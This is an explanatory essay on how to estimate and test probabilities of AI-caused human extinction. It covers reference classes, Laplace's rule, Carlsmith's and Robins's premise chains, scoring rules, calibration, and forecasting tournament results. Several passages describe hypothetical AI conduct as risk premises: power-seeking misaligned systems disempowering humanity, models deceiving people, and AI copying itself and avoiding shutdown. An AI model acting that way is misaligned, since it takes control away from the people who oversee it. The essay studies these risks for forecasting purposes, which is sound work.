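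Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody would take them seriously if they announced, without evidence, an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. That is true, but hardly anyone would object if they announced a one-in-a-billion chance, also without evidence. The 80% is ridiculous because it conflicts with a lot that people already know. Their argument shows that a p(doom) deserves far less trust than an asteroid estimate, but not that all p(doom) estimates are equally good.

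### Which past cases?

Even the insurer has to decide which drivers to count. A 19-year-old who drives a van in a quiet village is a teenager, a van driver and a villager, and each group has a different accident rate. This is the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and each may give a different frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an example from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

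The choice of reference class matters even more for AI doom. None of the many earlier technologies caused human extinction, but more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, so a forecaster who treats AI as a new technology starts from a very different frequency than one who treats humanity as a species. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains that in 2025 he lowered his estimate because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had all failed. A year later he decided that most of those predictions came from cranks and religious zealots, and that he should count only warnings by leading experts that their own field might cause extinction. Besides AI, he could think of one such case, nuclear weapons. This class is much more relevant, but it is too small to give a useful frequency, and the danger from nuclear weapons isn't over.

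Defining probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem, as Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007). A person who wants her credence to fit the evidence still has to decide which facts about the case should guide it, just as a frequentist has to decide which cases to count. For AI, following the natural advice to use every relevant fact leaves her with no past cases to go on. She can get plenty of past cases only by using a broader class that leaves out what people are worried about.

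### Counting safe years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the chance that a long run will be broken, and applied it to the sunrise. His rule can turn a record with no catastrophes into a probability. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance p of a catastrophe, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The probability of getting through n years is the average of (1 – p)ⁿ over all those values, which comes to 1/(n + 1). The probability of getting through another m years as well is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more years will be safe, given that n already have been. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a catastrophe in the next m years:

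m / (n + m + 1)

For the coming decade, m is 10, but a forecaster can start counting at very different times.

| Safe years counted | n | Chance of catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Since humans first appeared | 200,000 | 0.005% |
| Since the first electronic computers | 80 | 11% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 67% |

These estimates are all arithmetically correct, but the highest is more than 10,000 times the lowest. The longest record consists almost entirely of years without AI, so it provides very little evidence about AI. The shortest record covers the most relevant years, but four years are too few to outweigh the starting assumption that a yearly risk of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%. With no record at all, the formula gives 1/2 for the next year and 10/11 for the next ten, so the four-year estimate still depends mostly on the principle of indifference.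 The 11% estimate is close to Hubinger's and Hinton's figures but doesn't support them, because the formula would give 11% for any disaster that hasn't happened in 80 years of computing, however far-fetched.

A safe record may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors can observe one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a version of this problem that the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005. Even if planets are often destroyed, everyone who can check the record lives on a planet that has survived, and so sees a long run of safety. Robins concludes that humanity's survival so far is no reason to lower p(doom) at all. Philosophers disagree about whether that is right.

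The problem is much less serious for smaller disasters, because even one that killed a million people would leave many others to record it. Ord and colleagues suggest testing an estimate against smaller, more common disasters when a theory predicts how often those should occur. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, but nobody knows how the number of small AI accidents relates to the chance of one that kills everyone. The number of accidents in a decade is therefore hard to interpret, whether it is low or high.

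### Multiplying steps

Another approach is to divide the question into parts that are easier to judge. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
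3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and his overall estimate was about 5%. He called this figure "highly-unstable", and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate is unstable because small changes in the premises' probabilities compound. If all six probabilities were 61%, raising each to 68% would raise their product from about 5% to about 10%.

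Robins's estimates are easier to follow in detail because he published a probability for each step twice. He took his steps from Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, who lists 11 claims and says that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins's published p(doom) rose from 2.76% in June 2025 to 17.42% by August 2026. The table shows the probability he gave each claim. It omits the eleventh, that worrying about doom is bad reasoning, because he didn't use a number for it.

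| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will catch and stop a misaligned AGI (two claims combined) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50%, soon cut to 25% | 25% |
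| Aligning superintelligence is feasible | 20% | 20% |
| Once people have aligned it, there will be peace | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |

His 2026 total includes two routes to doom. On the main route, somebody builds a dangerous superintelligence and nobody has aligned it. Six of the claims have to be false for that to happen, so its probability is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 ≈ 47.5%

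He then gives a 70% chance that people fail to stop the hostile superintelligence and a 99% chance that it does not spare them, which leaves 32.9%. He also gives a 46.6% chance that superintelligence arrives without becoming hostile in this way, and a 20% chance that things go badly even then. That adds 9.3 percentage points, for a total of 42.2%.

This is much higher than 17.42% because Robins then allowed for other considerations. In 2025 he multiplied his result of 30.6% by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because most superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. This gave him 2.76%. He called these numbers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Odds of 0.306 to 0.694 become about 0.04 to 1, so on his own assumptions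 the result should have been 3.8% rather than 2.76%. In 2026 he dropped this method and gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%, which makes 17.42%.

The new evidence about AI accounts for very little of the increase. He now thought AGI more likely to arrive soon, and he was less hopeful that intelligence would make AI good. But a year of alarming incidents that people survived had made him more confident that people would notice a dangerous system in time. These changes raised his unadjusted result from 37.5% to 42.2%. Under the old adjustment, his final figure would have risen from 3.4% to 3.8%. Nearly all of the rest came from giving less weight to other people's opinions, as he says.

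He also calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. With 80%, his answer would be 9.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, a standard alternative that he mentions, would give about 4.9%. The superforecasters' median doesn't quite match his question, since it covers any AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. His estimate also changes easily in conversation. According to Shapira's notes, it went from 3% to 8% in a debate after the first post.

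The decimal places in 17.42% don't mean anything, but the calculation is still useful. A reader who thinks people have a 50% chance of aligning superintelligence, not 20%, can change that number and see how the result changes, which she can't do with a gut estimate.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Pessimists, including Soares, complain that this method makes doom look less likely than it is. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, so a sceptic can get a small number by adding more steps. Carlsmith included an appendix on this problem.

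The multiplication itself is sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of what follows from it doesn't require the two to be independent. Each later probability does have to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and people find this hard. Suppose doom takes three steps, and all of them depend on whether alignment is hard, which has a 50% chance. If it is hard, each step has a probability of 90%, and if it is easy, 10%. Considered alone, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

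0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The mistake comes from ignoring how each step changes the probability of the next. If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second has a probability of 82%. If the second also happens, the third has a probability of 89%.

People may also avoid extreme numbers. If ten steps are each 99% likely, the product is 90%, but someone who gives each step 90% because 99% sounds arrogant will get 35%. A chain also usually follows only one route. Robins included a second, which raised his estimate from 33% to 42%. Carlsmith says his premises describe one specific worry among many, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could lose control of their future through gradual changes in institutions, without any catastrophe.

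Other mistakes raise the estimate. Carlsmith suggests that frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. Early accidents would then make later ones less likely to get out of hand, and a forecaster who ignored this would overestimate the risk. A pessimist can also treat survival as a series of conditions that must all be met. She might say that people must align the first superintelligence, keep it away from anyone who would misuse it, and stop everyone else from building a misaligned one. If she gives each condition 60% and multiplies them, survival comes out at 22% and doom at 78%.

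The complaint is fair about careless chains, but chains are not generally biased towards low answers. Robins's main route has eight factors and still gives 33%. A good check is to write the argument twice, as the steps to doom and as the steps to survival. If the two probabilities don't add up to roughly 100%, at least one chain is wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can also rest on a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord and colleagues studied this problem in safety reports on particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, that is the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

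P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the total risk. That is ten thousand times the report's figure, so the report's figure barely affects the total.

A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though mistakes can be fatal. One accelerator study used around 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the study had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. After the accelerator had been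 running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the study had not accounted for survivorship bias. They corrected for it and still found a tiny risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is high.

The correction makes extremely low values of p(doom) hard to defend. LeCun said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Ord and colleagues cite a probability of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or one in ten million per century. Suppose that, if LeCun's reasoning is wrong, the risk from AI this century is only 1%. For the total risk to stay below one in ten million, the chance that he is wrong would have to be below one in 100,000. Nobody's reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet is that reliable. LeCun was probably speaking loosely, and defending a figure such as 0.01% requires much less certainty.

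Very high estimates come down for the same reason. Suppose someone has an argument that leads to a 95% chance of doom. She gives it a 70% chance of being sound, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it isn't. Her p(doom) should then be

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%

The result depends on the 5%. If she has reasons to worry besides this argument, she might put the risk at 40% even if the argument fails, which would make her estimate 78.5%. The correction may raise or lower an estimate in the middle of the range.

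Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who makes this correction is guessing. That is true, but leaving the correction out means guessing that her argument has no chance of being wrong, which is worse. She can also look for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, and that if this was wrong, dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain old, dense stars that still exist. Finding a second argument is harder for AI, because many of the arguments on each side depend on the same assumptions about what a superintelligence would want.

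### Two beliefs of ten percent

Two forecasters may give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. A related idea is resilience, which is how little a forecaster's probability would change in response to new evidence.

Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of a deadly AI accident next year at 10%. A standard way to represent such beliefs is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which behaves like a record of *a* years with an accident and *b* years without one. The probability of an accident next year is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each new year adds 1 to *a* if there is an accident and 1 to *b* if there isn't.

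| | Probability now | After a year with an accident | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 2/11, or 18% | 1/11, or 9.1% |
| Beta(100, 900) | 10% | 101/1001, or 10.1% | 100/1001, or 9.99% |

One accident would nearly double the first forecaster's estimate but hardly change the second's. They should still make the same decision today if it depends only on next year's risk, but they differ in how much they could learn by waiting. The first forecaster also shouldn't expect her estimate to rise on average, because if she did, she should already have raised it. She sees a 10% chance that it will rise to 18% and a 90% chance that it will fall to 9.1%, and weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average to her current 10%.

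Alexander's remark that people should hold their probabilities about AI lightly is about resilience. The estimates have changed as lightly held ones should. Carlsmith's at least doubled in about a year, and Robins's final figure grew sixfold. But if someone has little evidence and no incident or experiment ever changes her estimate, she is treating her opinion like the Beta(100, 900) belief without having the thousand years of records. This doesn't apply if she can explain why the news was equally likely whether or not AI leads to doom, as some people did after the attack on Hugging Face.

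It is hard to say what evidence should change a p(doom), because nobody can observe repeated cases of doom and adjust the estimate to match. Cosmos Institute distinguishes the final probability from quantities that are easier to measure, such as how often present alignment techniques fail and under what conditions models deceive people. It compares these to hospitalization rates early in the COVID pandemic, when the fatality rate was still uncertain. Cosmos Institute still rejects p(doom), but a forecaster can use such measurements to make her estimate less arbitrary.

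When evidence is thin, a forecaster should be ready to revise her estimate. Thin evidence doesn't justify saying 50%, since that figure depends on how a person lists the outcomes, or zero, which no evidence could ever change. She can also say in advance how far she would move. For example, she might give 10% now and plan to lower it to 4% if alignment techniques hardly ever fail in the next generation of models, or raise it to 25% if they still fail often. If those are the only two possibilities, 10% is the right number for her now only if she thinks the good result is about two and a half times as likely as the bad one.

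## Can anyone's calibration on such a question be tested?

A forecaster who revises her estimate sensibly can still be badly wrong. The usual check is to compare her past probabilities with what happened, which takes more than one outcome. If she gives a port strike a 10% chance and the dockers walk out, her estimate may have been too low, or she may just have been unlucky. But if she gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and forty of them happen, her estimates were too low.

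Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 20% of the events she gives a 20% chance happen, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can be calibrated on the single question of whether AI will destroy humanity. At best, a listener can check someone's record on other questions and decide how much they can infer from it about this one.

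### Calibrated but useless

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster worth listening to. Suppose it rains in a city on 20 days out of 100, and three people forecast the weather each morning. The first knows the city's average and says 20% every day. The second says 80% on 20 of the mornings, and it rains on 16 of those days. On the other 80 he says 5%, and it rains on 4 of them. The third has the same hunches as the second but rounds 80% up to 100% and 5% down to 0%.

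The first two are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second can help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. To tell them apart, we need a score that also rewards a forecaster for separating wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are penalties, so lower is better.

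| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 5% | yes | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 100% or 0% | no | 0.08 | infinite |

The second forecaster does best on both scores. The third does nearly as well on the Brier score, because he was right on 92 days and the penalty for each of the other eight is only 1 point. On the logarithmic score, if it rains on even one day when he gave rain a 0% chance, his penalty is infinite and later forecasts can't reduce it.

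### Why honesty gets the best score

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best result if she reports what she actually believes. Suppose her credence is 10% and she reports some number *r*. She expects a Brier penalty of

0.1 × (1 – *r*)² + 0.9 × *r*² = (*r* – 0.1)² + 0.09

The squared term is zero when *r* is 0.1 and positive for any other number, so she expects a larger penalty if she exaggerates or plays safe. With the logarithmic score, she expects a penalty of 0.33 if she reports 10%, 0.36 if she reports 20%, and 0.47 if she reports 1%.

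Under some reasonable-looking scores, a forecaster can do better by misreporting her belief. Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance of doom, and the penalty is the distance between the probability she reports, *r*, and the outcome (1 for doom, 0 otherwise). She would expect to lose 0.1 × (1 – *r*) + 0.9 × *r*, or 0.1 + 0.8*r*. This is lowest when *r* is zero, so she would do best by reporting no chance of doom.

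Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates of doom upwards. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should report its higher end, because the penalty for saying 0% and being wrong is infinite. They say more accurately in a footnote that she should report the mean of her range. Suppose she gives a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her mean is about 5%, fifty times the figure she thinks most likely. But 5% is also the credence she should act on, so the score hasn't inflated her estimate.

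None of this helps if the only question is extinction. If humanity survives until 2036, someone who gave doom by then a 10% chance gets a logarithmic penalty of 0.105, and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.010. A moderate mistake in forecasting one election could cancel out that difference.

### Everyone expects to pass

A forecaster's confidence that her probabilities are well calibrated is not evidence that they are, even if she has thought hard about them. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982) that any coherent forecaster must have this confidence.

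His theorem concerns someone who makes a long series of forecasts and learns each result before making the next. Suppose some of her forecasts are selected by a rule that doesn't depend on results still unknown when each forecast is made, such as all those between 9% and 11% or those made on Tuesdays. If she is coherent, she must be certain that, as the selection grows without limit, the share of those events that happen will match the average probability she gave them. This is because if she expected the events she calls 10% likely to happen 20% of the time, she would already be calling them 20% likely.

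The theorem describes what a coherent forecaster expects, whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose someone is certain that a coin lands heads 10% of the time and that the tosses are independent. If half of the first thousand tosses land heads, she regards this as an astonishing run of luck, goes on saying 10%, and remains certain that her forecasts will match the results in the end. She is coherent, but she can't learn from the tosses because she gave every other probability of heads a prior of zero. Dawid himself thought that the result counted against coherence as a standard. Similarly, a person whose p(doom) is 1% and a person whose p(doom) is 50% can each be sure of being well calibrated, and only outcomes can show that one of them isn't.

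### Seventeen percent

Some forecasters have track records that can be checked. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* uses the example of Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests and makes money on prediction markets. Suppose a client asks whether Joe Biden will be impeached and the team says 17%. Alexander argues that this number has properties that 38% doesn't have. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters would independently reach a similar number. When news makes impeachment more likely, the team raises its number by an amount that most people find sensible. An oil company that relied on the team's numbers would do better than a rival that picked numbers at random. Even the second digit can be informative, since research has found that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer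 to 23% of the time than 20%.

Alexander is right that a number for a one-off event such as Biden's impeachment can do everything we want a probability to do.

But the team earned its reputation on a different kind of question. Cosmos Institute replies that calibration on 17% describes a forecaster's general policy, not any single estimate, and that forecasters develop it on questions with short deadlines, many similar past events and a chance to correct course. Extinction by AI has none of these features. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point by arguing that we wouldn't expect aliens to land just because someone with a superb record of predicting elections said they would.

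The reply has limits, because wars, elections and commodity prices are also quite unlike one another, and the same people tend to forecast all of them well. They can also forecast further ahead than most people. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is an impressive difference, but forecasts about 2050 look decades ahead.

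Good forecasters have done unusually badly on AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander now calls it a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and automated forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts told him that these misses may all reflect a single mistake. AI abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is wrong about the pace will be wrong about dozens of questions at once, and may still do well later. Others suspect that the usual winning method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing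 power and data).

Skilled forecasters can be much less sure of their own numbers on a question like this than they would be on one about an impeachment. Samotsvety (2024) published team members' comments on their forecasts for possible precursors of existential catastrophe. One wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and considered polling himself and taking the geometric mean. The geometric mean of those figures is 2% and the ordinary average is about 10%, so the choice of average would change his answer fivefold.

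### The forecaster who never goes below one percent

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record on other questions would be useless even if skill did carry over, because mistakes about rare events hardly affect scores. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

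The numbers depend on two assumptions. First, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one question in 100 has a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters follow the same policy on the other 99. Second, F and G answer different questions, so G may come out ahead just because hers were easier. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance from this luck at about 0.1 per question, while F's true advantage per question is about 0.01² on the logarithmic score and 0.01³ on the Brier score. Luck averages out slowly, so it takes roughly 1/0.01⁴, or 10⁸, questions to make it smaller than F's advantage on the logarithmic score, and 1/0.01⁶, or 10¹², on the Brier score.

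Forecasting tournaments usually let people answer the same questions, which removes most of the luck. The calculation that follows is not Narayanan and Kapoor's. It keeps their two forecasters but gives both the same questions, so that whenever F and G agree their scores are identical and cancel out. Only the questions with true probabilities below 1% matter. Take one where the truth is 0.5%, so that F says 0.5% and G says 1%:

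- If the event doesn't happen, F leads by ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005.
- If it happens, G leads by ln(0.01/0.005), or about 0.69.

On average, F leads by 0.995 × 0.005 – 0.005 × 0.69, or about 0.0015. Averaging over all true probabilities from 0 to 1% gives a lead of about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, her expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total:

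N × 0.0025 = 1.645 × 0.05 × √N

N = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080

About 1,000 questions are therefore enough if all of them have true probabilities below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in 100 falls below 1%, so F and G need about 100 times as many. The same steps work for the Brier score.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
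| Different for F and G, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| The same for both, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same for both, all probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

Larger exaggerations take even fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So testing can reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks.

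A test like this still wouldn't show whose p(doom) to believe. It would need a thousand questions about unlikely events, far more than any tournament has asked and resolved, and the events would have to be independent, which a thousand questions about AI would not be. The events would also have to resolve within a few years, as coups and bank failures do. The test could show that G overestimates the chances of those events, but someone can be excellent at judging coups and completely wrong about what a superintelligence would do. Likewise, a forecaster who never gives small risks a low enough probability may give doom 10% for unrelated reasons.

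### What became of the forecasts of 2022

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the closest thing to a real test. For the tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast both the risk of extinction and many nearer events. The experts were much more worried about extinction than the superforecasters were. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, so the institute could check whether people who forecast near-term events more accurately were more or less worried about extinction.

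The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the present trend will continue. These methods did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Applied to extinction, the no-change method would give a probability of zero every year and would be right every year before an extinction happened.

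Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The other three questions in the table asked about scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models.

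| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave the actual result a higher probability every time, by factors of about 3.7, 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally beforehand could multiply these factors and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, and one wrong assumption about that could have caused every miss. Together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by about three or four to one.

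The experts were not better in general, either. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect their own field to progress quickly, and AI did progress quickly.

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. People who had been right about the near future were about as worried about extinction as the rest. The near-term results therefore don't show that the more worried group is right about doom as well.

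This result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence. There were few questions and many were related, so much of a forecaster's rank depends on luck, which could hide a real connection. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will again have badly underestimated the pace of AI, though they won't necessarily have been wrong about its dangers.

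### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The XPT could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so for its long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. When researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

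According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the method assumes that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth and that she has no easier way to predict the others' answers. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI doom. There is little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and forecasters can now use the XPT's published results to predict each other's answers. Suppose the last tournament's median was 1% and a new participant is convinced that the risk is 10%. She expects the others to stay near 1%, so she will earn most by answering about 1% too. If everyone reasons this way, the estimates will converge even if nobody has learned anything about AI.

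The XPT's own figures still have some value. Its forecasters had no earlier median to copy in 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind up to the time they wrote. But a good reciprocal score shows that someone understands other forecasters, who may all be wrong. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

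### Milestones

Another option is to test people on events that should happen, or fail to happen, on the way to doom. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI milestones because they come often enough for a forecaster to build up a record. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that estimates of doom are no more rigorous now than in 2024, but add that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI progress and thinks it extremely valuable.

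A milestone has to be precise enough for people to agree on whether AI has reached it, but that precision often makes it less interesting. When Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity as doing well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought policymakers could learn very little from it, because passing an exam is different from doing a job.

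The benchmark used to score a forecast may also be faulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who expected scores of around 90% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI models to fix. Scores ended up nearer 80%, so for once the forecasters had expected too much. The article's writer was puzzled and doubted that faulty questions were to blame. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the forecasters' apparent error.

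The choice of milestones also matters. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and came up with 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. People expected the answers to the questions that would be settled by 2030 to move their estimates of the risk about nine times as much as answers to questions from popular forecasting websites.

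Even the best near-term questions may do little to resolve disagreements about AI risk. In another of the institute's projects, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, worried and sceptical forecasters began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected the most useful near-term question to close the gap by only one point. One candidate was whether an independent body would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. On average, they expected to move by 0.01 × 0.9, or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If it does happen, it will be strong evidence against them, because they called it very unlikely and will also have to raise their estimate of the danger.

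### Smaller disasters

AI could also do great harm without ending the world, and people would be around to record it. In September 2026 the institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of such harms on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO (Harford calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web once a week and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median probability.

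The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, from four models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute's panel of human experts gave 2% for a similar question.

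Forecasts of smaller disasters are more useful for testing. AIRO also forecasts the total harm from AI incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks". By 2030 it should be possible to judge whether the models gave sensible probabilities for the less severe levels.

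Until then, the case for trusting the models rests on their record on other subjects. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting ability, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had been settled, mostly those with the nearest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection to relying on Samotsvety's record therefore also applies to the models. Nor are the models a fully independent check on people, since they can find the experts' published estimates on the web.

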